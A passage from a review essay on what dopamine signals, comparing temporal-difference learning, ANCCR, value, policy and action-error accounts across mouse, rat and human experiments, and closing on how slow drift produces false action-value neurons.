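Qian and colleagues designed the belief-state model by hand for this task. They also trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of past inputs from one moment to the next, to test whether networks could learn such states without being given them. Each network had at most 50 internal units, received only the odours and water that a mouse would get, and was trained only on the TD error in its own value estimates.

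Like the belief-state model, the trained networks reproduced the dopamine results because unannounced water raised their value estimates between trials. When nothing was happening, their internal activity settled towards a fixed pattern that resembled the pre-transition state. With unannounced water, it took longer to settle, and a linear probe could read out something like the wait state. In every network that showed the reduced response to odour A, the probe accounted for at least 57% of the variation in the wait state.

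The networks learned their own states from the animal's inputs, which is the best answer so far to the suspicion that TD theorists choose states to suit the data. The researchers still picked the type of network, its size and its training procedure, and they acknowledge that the brain could not train in the same way, on large batches of stored experience. But those choices could stay the same across experiments, whereas a hand-made set of states usually has to change.

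### The same data and ANCCR

ANCCR has trouble with this experiment because its calculation starts from the backward association, and every later step depends on that value. The two groups with extra water get odour A equally often, and in each group half of all the water follows odour A. The backward association is therefore nearly the same with or without odour C.

Qian and colleagues ran the published ANCCR code with 21,000 parameter combinations, including those from earlier papers, and none produced the measured pattern. Changing the relative weight of forward-looking and backward-looking associations altered the size of the fall but left it about equal in the two conditions. They also showed that the belief-state model and the networks could reproduce an earlier contingency experiment in rats that had supported ANCCR.

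So this version of ANCCR is wrong about this task. A defender could give it a richer account of what an animal knows between trials, which is the change that solved the same problem for TD learning. Qian and colleagues themselves suggest that looking back from rewards might help an animal work out its states.

### Can a free state representation fit anything?

In The Transmitter, Namboodiri objects that the number of ways to adjust TD learning is "technically unbounded", because the theory does not specify its own inputs. If supporters credit the whole family of TD models whenever one version succeeds, but blame the choice of version whenever one fails, no result can refute the theory. He adds that colleagues have told him it isn't falsifiable and should serve as a tool for thinking.

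The worry has a simple mathematical basis. Rearranging the TD error gives

V(next) = [δ − r + V(now)] / γ

If we treat any dopamine recording as the prediction error, δ, and pick a starting value, we can work forwards to calculate a value curve that fits the recording perfectly. The formula alone therefore can't rule out any single recording.

Learning adds a constraint. Once a TD learner has finished learning, its errors after any situation it can recognise must average zero, or it would still be revising its estimate. A steady rise in dopamine on every trial of a well-trained animal seems to violate this, since learning should have eliminated a persistent positive error. In The Transmitter, Namboodiri describes how theorists have explained such rises by adding mechanisms that bias the value estimates and then correct them. Theorists could also assume a different state representation, since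 that determines which situations the learner can recognise.

Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter that his group had rerun Jeong and colleagues' tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though the work was then unpublished. He thought the original experiments might refute one instance of the model but were far from refuting the whole class. Namboodiri accepted that as fair but replied that no single instance covers all the results, and that animals can't be using a different algorithm for each paper's experiments.

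Both are right. The results don't refute the family of TD models, but if each experiment requires a new version, each success supports the family less than it would support one fixed model. Naoshige Uchida, who led the Harvard work, proposes in The Transmitter that experiments should test properties common to all TD models, regardless of implementation. His example is an experiment that teleported mice through a virtual corridor to see whether dopamine follows sudden changes in value.

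### Three rules that every prediction error must obey

Economists faced a similar problem with utility. Nobody can observe it, so a theory that people maximise it might seem compatible with any behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson asked what choices would have to look like if people were maximising some utility, whatever it was. In the simplest case, someone who picks x over y can't later pick y over x, so one clear reversal refutes every version of the theory.

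Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, applied this method to dopamine. They objected to the usual procedure, in which researchers assume a learning rule and assume that reward is proportional to money or juice, then calculate a prediction error for each trial and look for brain activity that correlates with it. If no correlation appears, either assumption may be wrong. Even a strong correlation may be weak evidence for prediction error, because other signals can look almost identical. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the prediction error and the plain reward followed nearly the same path. Comparing models also shows only which of them fits best, and all of them may be wrong.

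Their alternative starts with a person who holds a lottery and then learns which prize it has paid. The function δ(z, p) gives the dopamine response to prize z from lottery p. A prediction-error account needs some number for how rewarding each prize is and another for how rewarding each lottery seemed beforehand, but nobody has to specify what those numbers are. The response must depend only on these two numbers, rising with the first and falling with the second, and it must be the same whenever the two are equal.

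Three axioms follow. The examples use the prizes in their experiment, winning $5 and losing $5.

| Axiom | What it requires | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent prize dominance | If winning gives a larger response than losing from one lottery, it does so from every lottery that can pay either | Winning gives the larger response when the chance of winning is 25%, but losing does when it is 75% |
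| Coherent lottery dominance | If winning gives a larger response from lottery p than from lottery q, so does losing | Winning gives a larger response at 25% than at 75%, but losing gives a larger response at 75% than at 25% |
| No surprise equivalence | Fully expected prizes all give the same response | A certain win gives a larger response than a certain loss |

With only two possible prizes, some prediction-error model fits the data if and only if the data satisfy all the axioms. With more prizes, the data must also meet further conditions.

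The axioms also distinguish the prediction-error account from two older ones. If dopamine signals salience, meaning how striking an event is, unlikely wins and unlikely losses should both produce large responses, which would violate the first two axioms but not the third. If dopamine simply registers reward, a certain win should release more dopamine than a certain loss, which would violate the third.

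Caplin and Dean describe a test in which people in a brain scanner held lotteries with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. Rutledge and colleagues published the results in 2010. Activity in the striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula violated them and looked more like salience. The test could therefore have counted against the theory, and it did in the anterior insula. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues later applied the same criteria to magnetic recordings from people gambling (*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, 2012).

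Scanners measure blood oxygen, not dopamine, so the 2010 result is indirect. The third axiom also requires equal responses to all fully expected rewards, and a small or noisy study may miss a real difference. More important for this dispute, the axioms cover only the moment when someone learns the outcome. They don't test whether expectations pass back through time as they do in TD learning, and ANCCR gives much the same pattern in simple tasks. ANCCR might fail the third axiom, because in the earlier example it left a response of about 0.1 to a fully expected reward of size 1, and the same arithmetic leaves about 0.2 for a reward twice as large. But a TD model with uncertainty about exactly when the reward will come would also leave some response.

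### A subtraction built into the circuit

Another way to avoid the problem of states is to feed a known signal into the dopamine system and measure the output. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) did this in mice. They worked with D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that carry one type of dopamine receptor and influence the dopamine neurons in return.

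The first experiment replaced reward with laser stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. An odour came before each stimulation. Over days of training, five mice developed a dopamine response to the odour, a dip when the stimulation was omitted and a smaller response when it came as expected. Three control mice did not. The odour response and the dip were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Meanwhile, the D1 neurons came to respond more to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as a value estimate should.

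The central experiment used untrained mice. Campbell and colleagues stimulated the D1 neurons in seven patterns, including steady trains and rising and falling ramps, and measured dopamine. If the circuit computes a TD error and the D1 activity stands for value, the output should follow the continuous form of the equation:

output = dV/dt + (ln γ) × V

The first term gives a burst when stimulation starts and a dip when it stops. The second matters when stimulation is steady. If γ is 1, ln γ is zero and the output returns to baseline. If γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, so dopamine should settle below baseline, and further below for stronger stimulation, as it did. The best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, which makes ln γ about −0.63. An earlier study of mice waiting for rewards had found 0.56, although another had found about 0.9.

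A filter with one such subtraction predicted 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data that Campbell and colleagues had held back. A filter without the subtraction did worse, and filters with more than one did no better. In a separate test with real water rewards, Campbell and colleagues used a drug to silence the lateral nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to expected water and less to the odour that predicted it, as they should if the drug had removed the expectation. Their response to unexpected water did not increase, which also fits that explanation.

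This is the strongest recent evidence for the prediction-error account, because it doesn't depend on a guess about the animal's states. The circuit computes something close to the temporal difference of whatever signal the D1 neurons send, but the result is a TD error only if that signal is value. Many neural circuits respond more to change than to steady input, and that alone doesn't show that they compute prediction errors. The evidence that D1 activity is value-like comes from the odour training, where the effects were small, and from the drug experiment, which silenced the whole area and not just the D1 neurons.

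*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) includes reactions to the study. Namboodiri called it valuable but said that it does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. This defence is plausible in outline, since ANCCR subtracts what earlier events already explain, but a simulation of the seven patterns would make it more persuasive. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wanted to see whether the stimulation changes an animal's choices. He also pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions might have contributed.

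### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

Newer evidence from Namboodiri's laboratory supports the opposite conclusion. Burke and colleagues trained separate groups of mice to expect sugar after a tone and varied only the gap between trials. The last column shows the gap multiplied by the number of trials.

| Gap between trials | Trials before mice licked to the tone | Approximate total time |
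|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total time mice take to learn hardly changes as the gap between trials increases, up to ten minutes. Mice that had ten times as many trials in an hour learned no faster. The rule that total time stays constant fails when trials are an hour apart, where it predicts learning after 1.3 trials.

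Learning speed depended on the interval between rewards rather than between tones. When sugar followed only half the tones, with the tones still a minute apart, mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, so the unrewarded tones didn't slow them down. Several more mundane explanations also failed. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50, and leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help. Adding other tones during the ten-minute gaps didn't slow learning.

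ANCCR predicts this rule. It updates the backward association only at rewards, but it tracks the overall rates of tones and rewards all the time. Bayes' rule applies only if the association and the rates cover the same stretch of experience, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must change the association ten times as much.

Standard TD learning has no such rule, because its learning rate is a free setting. Burke and colleagues compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. ANCCR scored 347.2 and a microstimulus TD model scored 445.5. When they gave the TD model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards, its score improved to 352.7, close to ANCCR's, but it still needed more total time at longer gaps. They call the addition ad hoc because TD learning updates at every moment, with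 no reason to scale the updates by the time between rewards.

They are right that it is ad hoc, but the result is more relevant to how fast animals learn than to what dopamine signals. A brain could use dopamine as a reward prediction error and still adjust the size of each update to how often rewards arrive. Qian and colleagues suggest that such flexible timescales might also improve TD models.

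The same paper also found that the dopamine dip at missing sugar developed much later than the burst at the tone, though in TD learning the two should develop together. In mice that got sugar after half the tones, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. The dip's small size doesn't explain the delay, because the tone response had reached 95% of its final level before the dip reached half of its own. ANCCR allows for this order, since in that model a missing reward counts as an event only once the animal has learned the association. Uchida objects in The Transmitter that ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to make the dip larger when the missing reward was more likely, which TD learning explains directly. A TD model could produce the late dip if the animal learned first that sugar follows the tone and only later when it comes. Burke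 and colleagues accept that, but point out that such a model could not also show the error moving gradually back from reward to cue, a pattern that other researchers have reported as evidence for TD learning.

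## Does dopamine report value, a change in value, or something else?

The experiments described so far mostly measured brief bursts and dips. Dopamine in the striatum can also rise steadily for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Researchers first reported this pattern, called a ramp, in 2013.

A dopamine ramp looks like value rising as an animal approaches a reward. Suppose a mouse is walking towards one unit of reward, and each extra step of delay cuts the value by a tenth. The value is 0.59 five steps away, 0.73 three steps away and 0.9 one step away. Several researchers proposed that ramps represent this rising value and keep the animal motivated. Berke argued in 2018 that dopamine conveys motivational value even within fractions of a second. On his account, receptors on the ends of the dopamine fibres control this dopamine release independently of activity in the cell bodies.

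A TD error should not ramp once the mouse knows the route. When the mouse moves from three steps away to two, the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and it is zero at every other step too. Lloyd and Dayan's *Tamping Ramping* (2015) explored three explanations for the dopamine ramps that researchers nevertheless saw: uncertainty about when the animal will act, a direct effect of dopamine on choice, and a link between dopamine and how vigorously the animal moves.

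### The shape of a ramp is not enough

The continuous TD error that Campbell and colleagues used, dV/dt + (ln γ) × V, shows why the dispute was hard to settle from ramps. If value grows exponentially at rate k as the animal approaches the reward, then dV/dt = kV and the error is (k + ln γ) × V. When k equals −ln γ, the rate that the discount factor implies, the error is zero. When k is larger, the error is proportional to value, so both ramp up until the animal reaches the reward.

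The two curves then have the same shape and differ only in height. Height can't show which curve dopamine follows, because nobody knows how much fluorescence corresponds to one unit of value. Dopamine would therefore correlate perfectly with value even if it encoded the error.

### Teleporting mice

Uchida's group looked for conditions in which value and its rate of change would have different time courses. *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019), published in *Cell* in 2020, describes the resulting experiment. Mice with their heads held still ran or rested on a wheel while a virtual corridor moved past at constant speed. They received a drop of water near the end of the corridor, whatever they did. After several days of training, calcium signals in dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum rose over the last three or four seconds of the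 approach.

On some trials the researchers suddenly moved the mouse forward, froze the scene or changed its speed. Positions in the table run from 0 to 100, with the water at 97.

| Change to the scene | If dopamine reports value | If dopamine reports the change in value | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump to position 70 | Steps up and stays up | Large, brief burst | Burst 2.25 times the usual ramp's peak |
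| Short jump to position 70 | Steps up to the same level | Smaller burst | Burst 1.35 times the usual ramp's peak |
| Five-second freeze at position 70 | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline |
| Scene moves at double speed | Same peak at the water | Higher peak | Higher peak |
| Scene moves at half speed | Same peak at the water | Lower peak | Lower peak |

The two jumps are the most informative comparison. Both end at the same place, and so at the same value, but the long jump produces a larger change in value. In 9 of 11 mice, the signal differed from what the value hypothesis predicts in the way a prediction error should. The freeze is weaker evidence because a mouse might decide that the trial has been cancelled, in which case value would fall too.

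A sudden jump is also visually surprising, so Kim and colleagues varied the amount of water. The same jump produced a larger burst when the water reward was larger, and mice that had not learned to expect water showed no such response. In another test, jumps of equal length produced larger bursts nearer the water, which suggests that value rises increasingly steeply along the corridor, as it must for the prediction error to ramp up.

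The pattern showed up in measurements other than calcium in the fibres. Of 18 individual dopamine neurons, 14 responded more strongly to the long jump than to the ordinary approach, including some whose firing fell during a normal run. A dopamine sensor also showed the burst after a long jump. The pattern also appeared when mice watched a black bar move down a screen towards the position that brought water, so ramps don't require an animal to travel.

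Uchida reports in The Transmitter that backward jumps, away from the reward, briefly lowered dopamine in published tests. He adds that ANCCR does not reproduce these results, although Jeong and colleagues had claimed it did.

This is strong evidence against the view that these ramps represent value, but it does not show what the receiving cells do with them. Kim and colleagues accept that cells downstream might recover value from its rate of change by adding up the changes over time. Dopamine could then help to motivate an animal even though its concentration is not a value estimate.

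### Why the error might not go away

If a ramp is a prediction error, something must prevent learning from removing it. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, suggest that learned values leak away. Each visit to a place raises its value estimate by a fraction a of the error, and the estimate then decays until the next visit. Learning settles when the gain equals the loss:

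a × δ ≈ fraction lost between visits × V

One of their simulated tasks has five steps, no discounting, a learning rate of 0.15 and a decay of 1% per step. Each value decays by about 5% between visits, so even when the animal has learned all it can, the remaining error is about a third of the value. The error therefore still ramps up over the five steps, with values of roughly 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26.

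This partly reconciles the two sides, since the error is proportional to value here except at the first cue. Kato and Morita also found that the ramp appeared under some state representations and not others, so a gradual change in representation could make it fade. But they could find no direct demonstration that the synapses thought to store value decay in this way.

Another recent proposal is that the brain makes two estimates of value. It gets one quickly from a map of the surroundings and builds the other slowly through TD learning. The prediction error compares a mixture of both estimates for the next place with the slow estimate alone for the present place. Suppose the map-based estimate for the next place is 0.8 and the slow estimate is 0.4 for both places. An equal mixture makes the next place worth 0.6, so the error is 0.2, ignoring discounting. The error shrinks as the slow estimate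 catches up.

Ramps sometimes fade with practice. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine while rats learned a sequence of actions. The rise began earlier and earlier in the sequence, until only a brief response to the most distant predictor remained. The longer signal returned when the value of the reward changed unexpectedly. By contrast, *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports ramps that grew steeper as mice learned to navigate a virtual environment.

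Dopamine ramps also depend on the time between trials. Floeder and colleagues played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar one second after it ended. The tone either held one pitch or changed steadily, and the gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Ramps appeared only when the pitch changed and the gap was short. They emerged on the first day of that condition and stayed stable for eight days, so practice does not always remove them.

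ANCCR predicted this result because it assumes that frequent rewards shorten the memory for past events, and a short memory favours the part of the tone closest to the sugar. A value account can match the result if short gaps make animals discount the future more steeply, but one TD account needs the opposite assumption. Floeder and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to choose between theories. Kato and Morita have since reproduced the pattern with leaking values. The mice also licked in anticipation about as much without ramps as with them, which weakens the case that ramps supply the motivation.

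### The size of a lesson or its direction

All these explanations assume that dopamine helps an animal learn what to expect, but it might instead help the animal learn what to do. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, trained thirsty mice that were new to the task. A half-second tone played, and sweetened water arrived one second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but over hundreds of trials they got faster at collecting it, both by preparing during the delay and by reacting more quickly when it arrived.

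The researchers modelled this as a change in policy. In simplified form, their rule is

change in policy = β × performance error × recent activity

The performance error compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it was expected to. Dopamine sets the learning rate, β, which is how much the mouse changes after a trial. The performance error determines whether that change strengthens or weakens what the mouse just did.

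In an actor–critic system, the TD error trains both the policy and the value estimate, so policy learning alone does not contradict the prediction-error account. The disagreement is about whether dopamine determines the direction of the change or only its size.

Several results favour the size interpretation. The dopamine response to water in the nucleus accumbens did not shrink significantly over 800 trials, even as the response to the tone grew. The response to water in the first 100 trials did not predict how strongly dopamine would later respond to the tone, though nine mice are too few to rule out a link. Mice with larger early responses to water did end up slower to collect it (r = 0.81). This relationship would be surprising if a burst of dopamine simply strengthened good behaviour, but the model reproduced it.

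The model also learned less well when its dopamine-like unit carried the performance error instead of the learning rate. This shows that the rate signal was useful in that network, but a brain may not have the same design.

Stimulation offers a more direct test. If an artificial burst acts as an error, it adds to the animal's existing error, but if it acts as a learning rate, it multiplies that error. Suppose one trial has an error of +0.2 and another −0.2. Adding 0.5 gives +0.7 and +0.3, so both trials push behaviour in the same direction. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the errors to +0.4 and −0.4, so the trials push behaviour harder in opposite directions.

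Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at strengths matched to natural responses and let the animal's own behaviour determine when the stimulation came. Matching the strength matters because an unnaturally strong burst could produce learning that ordinary dopamine does not. They report several effects that the rate model predicted but value learning did not. This is the best evidence for the policy account, and it comes from the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, the source of much of the evidence for reward prediction errors.

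Joe Paton suggests in The Transmitter that policy learning may describe some parts of the brain while TD learning describes the ventral tegmental area and striatum. That division does not fully resolve the conflict, because Coddington and colleagues studied that same ventral tegmental area and striatum system.

### Errors about actions

An animal can also make a prediction about its own behaviour. If it usually turns left after a certain sound, a left turn is unsurprising and a right turn is not. The action prediction error is

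action taken − predicted probability of taking it

If an animal has a 60% chance of turning left, the error when it does so is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it keeps turning left, the error shrinks towards zero. The calculation doesn't use reward. A learner that uses this error strengthens whatever it often does, which is a simple way to form a habit.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence for such a signal in mice that chose between movements based on a sound. The signal was in dopamine released in the tail of the striatum, at the rear. The Transmitter reports that other dopamine cells reaching this region respond to threats but not to reward.

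This signal would be easy to mistake for a reward signal. In most tasks, animals learn to repeat the rewarded action, so the most rewarded action is also the most predictable one. If the response to that action shrinks during training, the cause could be either a better forecast of reward or a stronger habit. Separating these explanations requires changing the reward while the action stays equally likely, or changing how often the animal takes the action while the reward stays the same.

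An action error cannot fully replace a reward error, because on its own it would reinforce bad habits as readily as good ones. Some other process has to favour the rewarded action first. The two signals could therefore work together, with the reward error guiding early choices and the action error making them stable through repetition.

### Errors about flavours and neutral cues

Value reduces everything about a reward to one number. If a rat likes two flavours of milk equally, swapping the one it expects for the other produces no reward prediction error. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review studies in rats and humans that test whether dopamine signals only errors in value, and conclude that brief dopamine responses carry other information too. In one of the studies they cite, by Takahashi and colleagues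 (2017), dopamine neurons responded to errors about the sensory features of an expected reward.

A related experiment, sensory preconditioning, uses no reward in its first stage. An animal first learns that one neutral cue precedes another, such as a tone before a light. The animal then learns that the light predicts food. If it now expects food after the tone, it must have learned the link between the two cues before either had any value.

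Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats throughout this procedure. In both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine release tracked prediction errors about the neutral cues in the first stage and about reward in the second. In the final test, dopamine in the accumbens also reflected the value the rats had inferred for the first cue.

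Dopamine may also be needed for this learning. Kahnt and Schoenbaum's review draws on work by Sharpe and colleagues, who concluded in 2017 that brief dopamine responses are both sufficient and necessary for animals to learn such associations.

These results extend the idea of prediction errors well beyond reward. But a single pulse of dopamine doesn't indicate whether the flavour or the amount was unexpected, so the receiving cell would need other inputs, or different dopamine neurons would have to signal different errors.

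Not every experiment finds that dopamine responds to a change in a reward's identity. In rats trained by Collins and colleagues, it responded only when the value of the earned reward changed unexpectedly. Those rats were performing a practised sequence of actions, and the measurements covered changes lasting seconds. A sensory error signal may therefore depend on the task, or be too brief for some measurements to detect.

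### Novelty and salience

A simpler reading is that dopamine signals whatever is new or striking. The main evidence comes from unpleasant events. A painful shock is worse than nothing, so an unexpected one should produce a negative reward prediction error and reduce dopamine release. According to The Transmitter, Erin Calipari and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University found that foot shocks trigger dopamine release, as pleasant events do. In 2022 they reported that new stimuli evoked the largest responses. An earlier paper by Kutlu, Calipari and colleagues located the salience signal in the core of the nucleus accumbens.

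The result contrasts with the 1997 review by Schultz and colleagues, in which a puff of air to a monkey's hand produced no burst of firing. But a puff of air is much milder than a shock, and the air-puff experiment measured firing while the shock experiment measured release. Timing also matters, because dopamine that rises when a shock ends could be a prediction error in response to the animal's improved situation.

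TD learning can explain some dopamine responses to novelty if new things get a value bonus for being opportunities to learn. But this makes the theory more flexible, unless the size of the bonus is fixed beforehand.

Two results already described are also hard to explain by salience or novelty. The dopamine response to random drops of sugar grew with repetition, even though the sugar must have become less novel. In the virtual corridor, the response to a jump increased with the size of the water reward. More water could make the jump more salient, but then salience would depend on reward, and a salience account would be much harder to distinguish from a reward account.

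### A population of specialists

Many of these experiments averaged the activity of large numbers of cells or fibres. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from individual dopamine neurons in a more demanding task. Mice steered through a virtual maze and had to use what they saw along the way to choose a turn. The researchers imaged 303 neurons, nearly all in the ventral tegmental area, in 20 mice.

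Some dopamine neurons responded to what the mouse saw, some to its movements and others to the mental demands of the task. Daw tells The Transmitter that he had expected the standard prediction-error model to explain the data easily. It could not, because in that model every neuron receives the same error, so they should all respond alike.

Daw, Witten and their colleagues published a revised model in 2024, with Lee as its first author. It starts from the anatomy, since no dopamine neuron receives information about everything. Suppose value is a sum of contributions from separate features, such as a visual cue and the animal's position:

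V = V(cue) + V(position) + …

The prediction error can then be divided in the same way. If a cue raises expected reward by 0.3 while a wrong turn lowers it by 0.1, a neuron tied to the cue signals +0.3 and one tied to position signals −0.1. Together they signal the full error of +0.2. Someone who recorded only the first neuron might mistake it for a visual cell.

In this model, the population as a whole still signals prediction error, and the model also explains why single neurons look so different. It can be tested by checking what happens when a cue stops predicting reward. Neurons that respond to the cue should gradually stop responding, whereas a neuron that only responds to visual input should keep responding. Joshua Dudman objects in The Transmitter that the model matches the general pattern of the recordings but not the exact sizes of the responses.

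Differences between individual dopamine cells do not always produce differences between brain regions. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues found surprisingly similar activity in dopamine fibres in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum during a decision task (*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*).

### Which accounts can be true together

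Several of these accounts are compatible. Dopamine can signal action errors in the tail of the striatum and reward errors in the nucleus accumbens. Neurons in one cluster can specialise in different features while their combined activity signals a reward prediction error. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine in the accumbens can also signal errors about neutral cues during one stage of learning and errors about reward during another.

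Other pairs of accounts compete directly. The signal that jumped and fell back in the virtual corridor can't be both value and its rate of change. A dopamine burst can't set the direction of learning at a particular synapse if it sets only the size. ANCCR and TD learning are also opposing accounts of the same release in the accumbens core, so assigning them to different regions would not settle that dispute.

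A signal can therefore carry information about reward without being a value signal, and a narrow experiment can miss the difference. In the standard corridor task, Kim and colleagues found that the value model and the prediction-error model fitted the recordings about equally well (p = 0.49). Only the tests with jumps, pauses and changes of speed distinguished the two models. A study that recorded only from the accumbens would miss the action errors at the back of the striatum. One that began after training would miss the early responses that Coddington and colleagues linked to later behaviour.

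The same dopamine neurons can respond to different events when the animal's circumstances change. Jesse Goldberg and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons in male songbirds normally respond to water and to errors in the bird's own song. According to The Transmitter, when a female answered the song, both responses disappeared and the neurons responded to her call.

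## How can a search find value signals that are not there?

Dopamine neurons clearly respond to reward, and the dispute so far has been about what the response means. A search for value can also find an apparent signal in activity that has nothing to do with the task. Neuroscientists met this problem with action values, the rewards an animal expects from each of its possible actions. Many laboratories had reported neurons in the striatum whose activity tracks the value of one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that none of these reports had ruled out two simpler explanations.

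### The standard recipe

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses again and again between two actions, each of which brings a reward with some probability. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. Researchers can't observe what the animal expects, so they fit a learning model to its choices. After each trial, the model updates the value, Q, of the chosen action and leaves the other alone:

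new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

If α is 0.1 and Q is 0.5, a reward raises Q to 0.55 and a missing reward lowers it to 0.45. The model also assumes that the animal prefers the action with the higher value:

P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

Researchers choose the α and β that make the animal's actual choices most likely, then run the model through the session to get Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial. For each neuron, they fit

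spikes = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + noise

A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of b₁ and b₂ differs significantly from zero. At the usual 5% threshold, a coefficient is significant if its t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is beyond about ±2. Slightly under 10% of neurons should qualify by chance, since each gets two tests. Published studies had reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum were action-value neurons, depending on the threshold.

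### Neurons that wander

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tried the recipe on simulated neurons. When the firing rate followed an action value, the recipe identified 42% of the neurons as action-value neurons and missed the rest because of noise. They then simulated neurons whose firing rate changed by a small random amount after each trial, with no connection to the task, and the recipe again identified 42% as action-value neurons.

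They also took real recordings and paired them with action values from simulated sessions that the animals had never experienced:

| Source of the activity | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that follow an action value | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
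| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with unrelated values | 43% |

The t-test is misleading here because it assumes that trials are independent. Action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates drift slowly for many reasons, including tiredness and movement of the electrode. Suppose a session has 174 trials, but both series drift so slowly that it contains only about ten independent stretches. Two unrelated series of ten points typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. If the t-test is run as though there were 174 independent points, a correlation of that size has a t-value of 4.6.

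Longer sessions don't reduce the share of false positives. It did not fall when Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks. For random walks it should rise, because a smaller correlation is enough to pass the test as trials accumulate, while the two series keep drifting.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, found that about 70% of some 40,000 recorded neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum at the time of the recording. Many of these correlations remained significant after a correction for the number of neurons tested, but that correction does not account for drift.

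Testing predictions on held-out trials doesn't solve the problem either, because a slow trend learned from one part of a session often continues into the next. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated drifting neurons and unrelated behaviour. With test trials picked at random, the neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation. With continuous blocks of test trials, they still appeared to predict it in 54% of simulations when the behaviour switched between two states and in 92% when it drifted.

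### Policy that looks like value

The second explanation involves neurons that really do follow the task but represent a policy. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner without a critic, which stores a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−W)). After each trial,

change in W = α × (+1 if rewarded, −1 if not) × (a − P)

where a is 1 if the learner took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2. With α at 0.17 and W at zero, a reward for action 1 raises W by 0.085 and P from 0.50 to 0.52. If the two actions pay off with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average change in W is 2αP(1 − P)(p₁ − p₂). The learner therefore responds to the difference between the payoffs and not to how good either one is.

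The simulated task had four blocks:

| Chance of reward from action 1 | Chance of reward from action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

If a neuron fires more when the learner favours action 1, its activity follows the last column. That column correlates at 0.71 with the first column and −0.71 with the second, so the neuron appears to track both action values, although the learner has computed neither.

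The recipe should classify this neuron as a policy neuron, because both coefficients should be significant, with opposite signs. But spike counts are noisy, so either coefficient can miss significance. If each has a 40% chance of reaching it, and the two are independent, both will do so 16% of the time and exactly one 48% of the time. The neuron is then three times as likely to be classified as an action-value neuron as to show the policy pattern. In the full simulation, 38% of policy neurons were classified as action-value neurons and 14% showed the policy pattern. Adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the 38% only to 36%. Comparing fitted models doesn't help either, unless one of them learns a policy without values.

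Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose an experiment that deals with both problems by mixing the four conditions at random from trial to trial and marking each with its own colour. Once the animal has learned the conditions, researchers test each neuron against the sum and the difference of the true reward probabilities, which are uncorrelated across the four conditions. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, whereas an action-value neuron should follow both. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random walks. The test has to use the true probabilities because values fitted to the choices still drift.

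### The reanalysis and the reply

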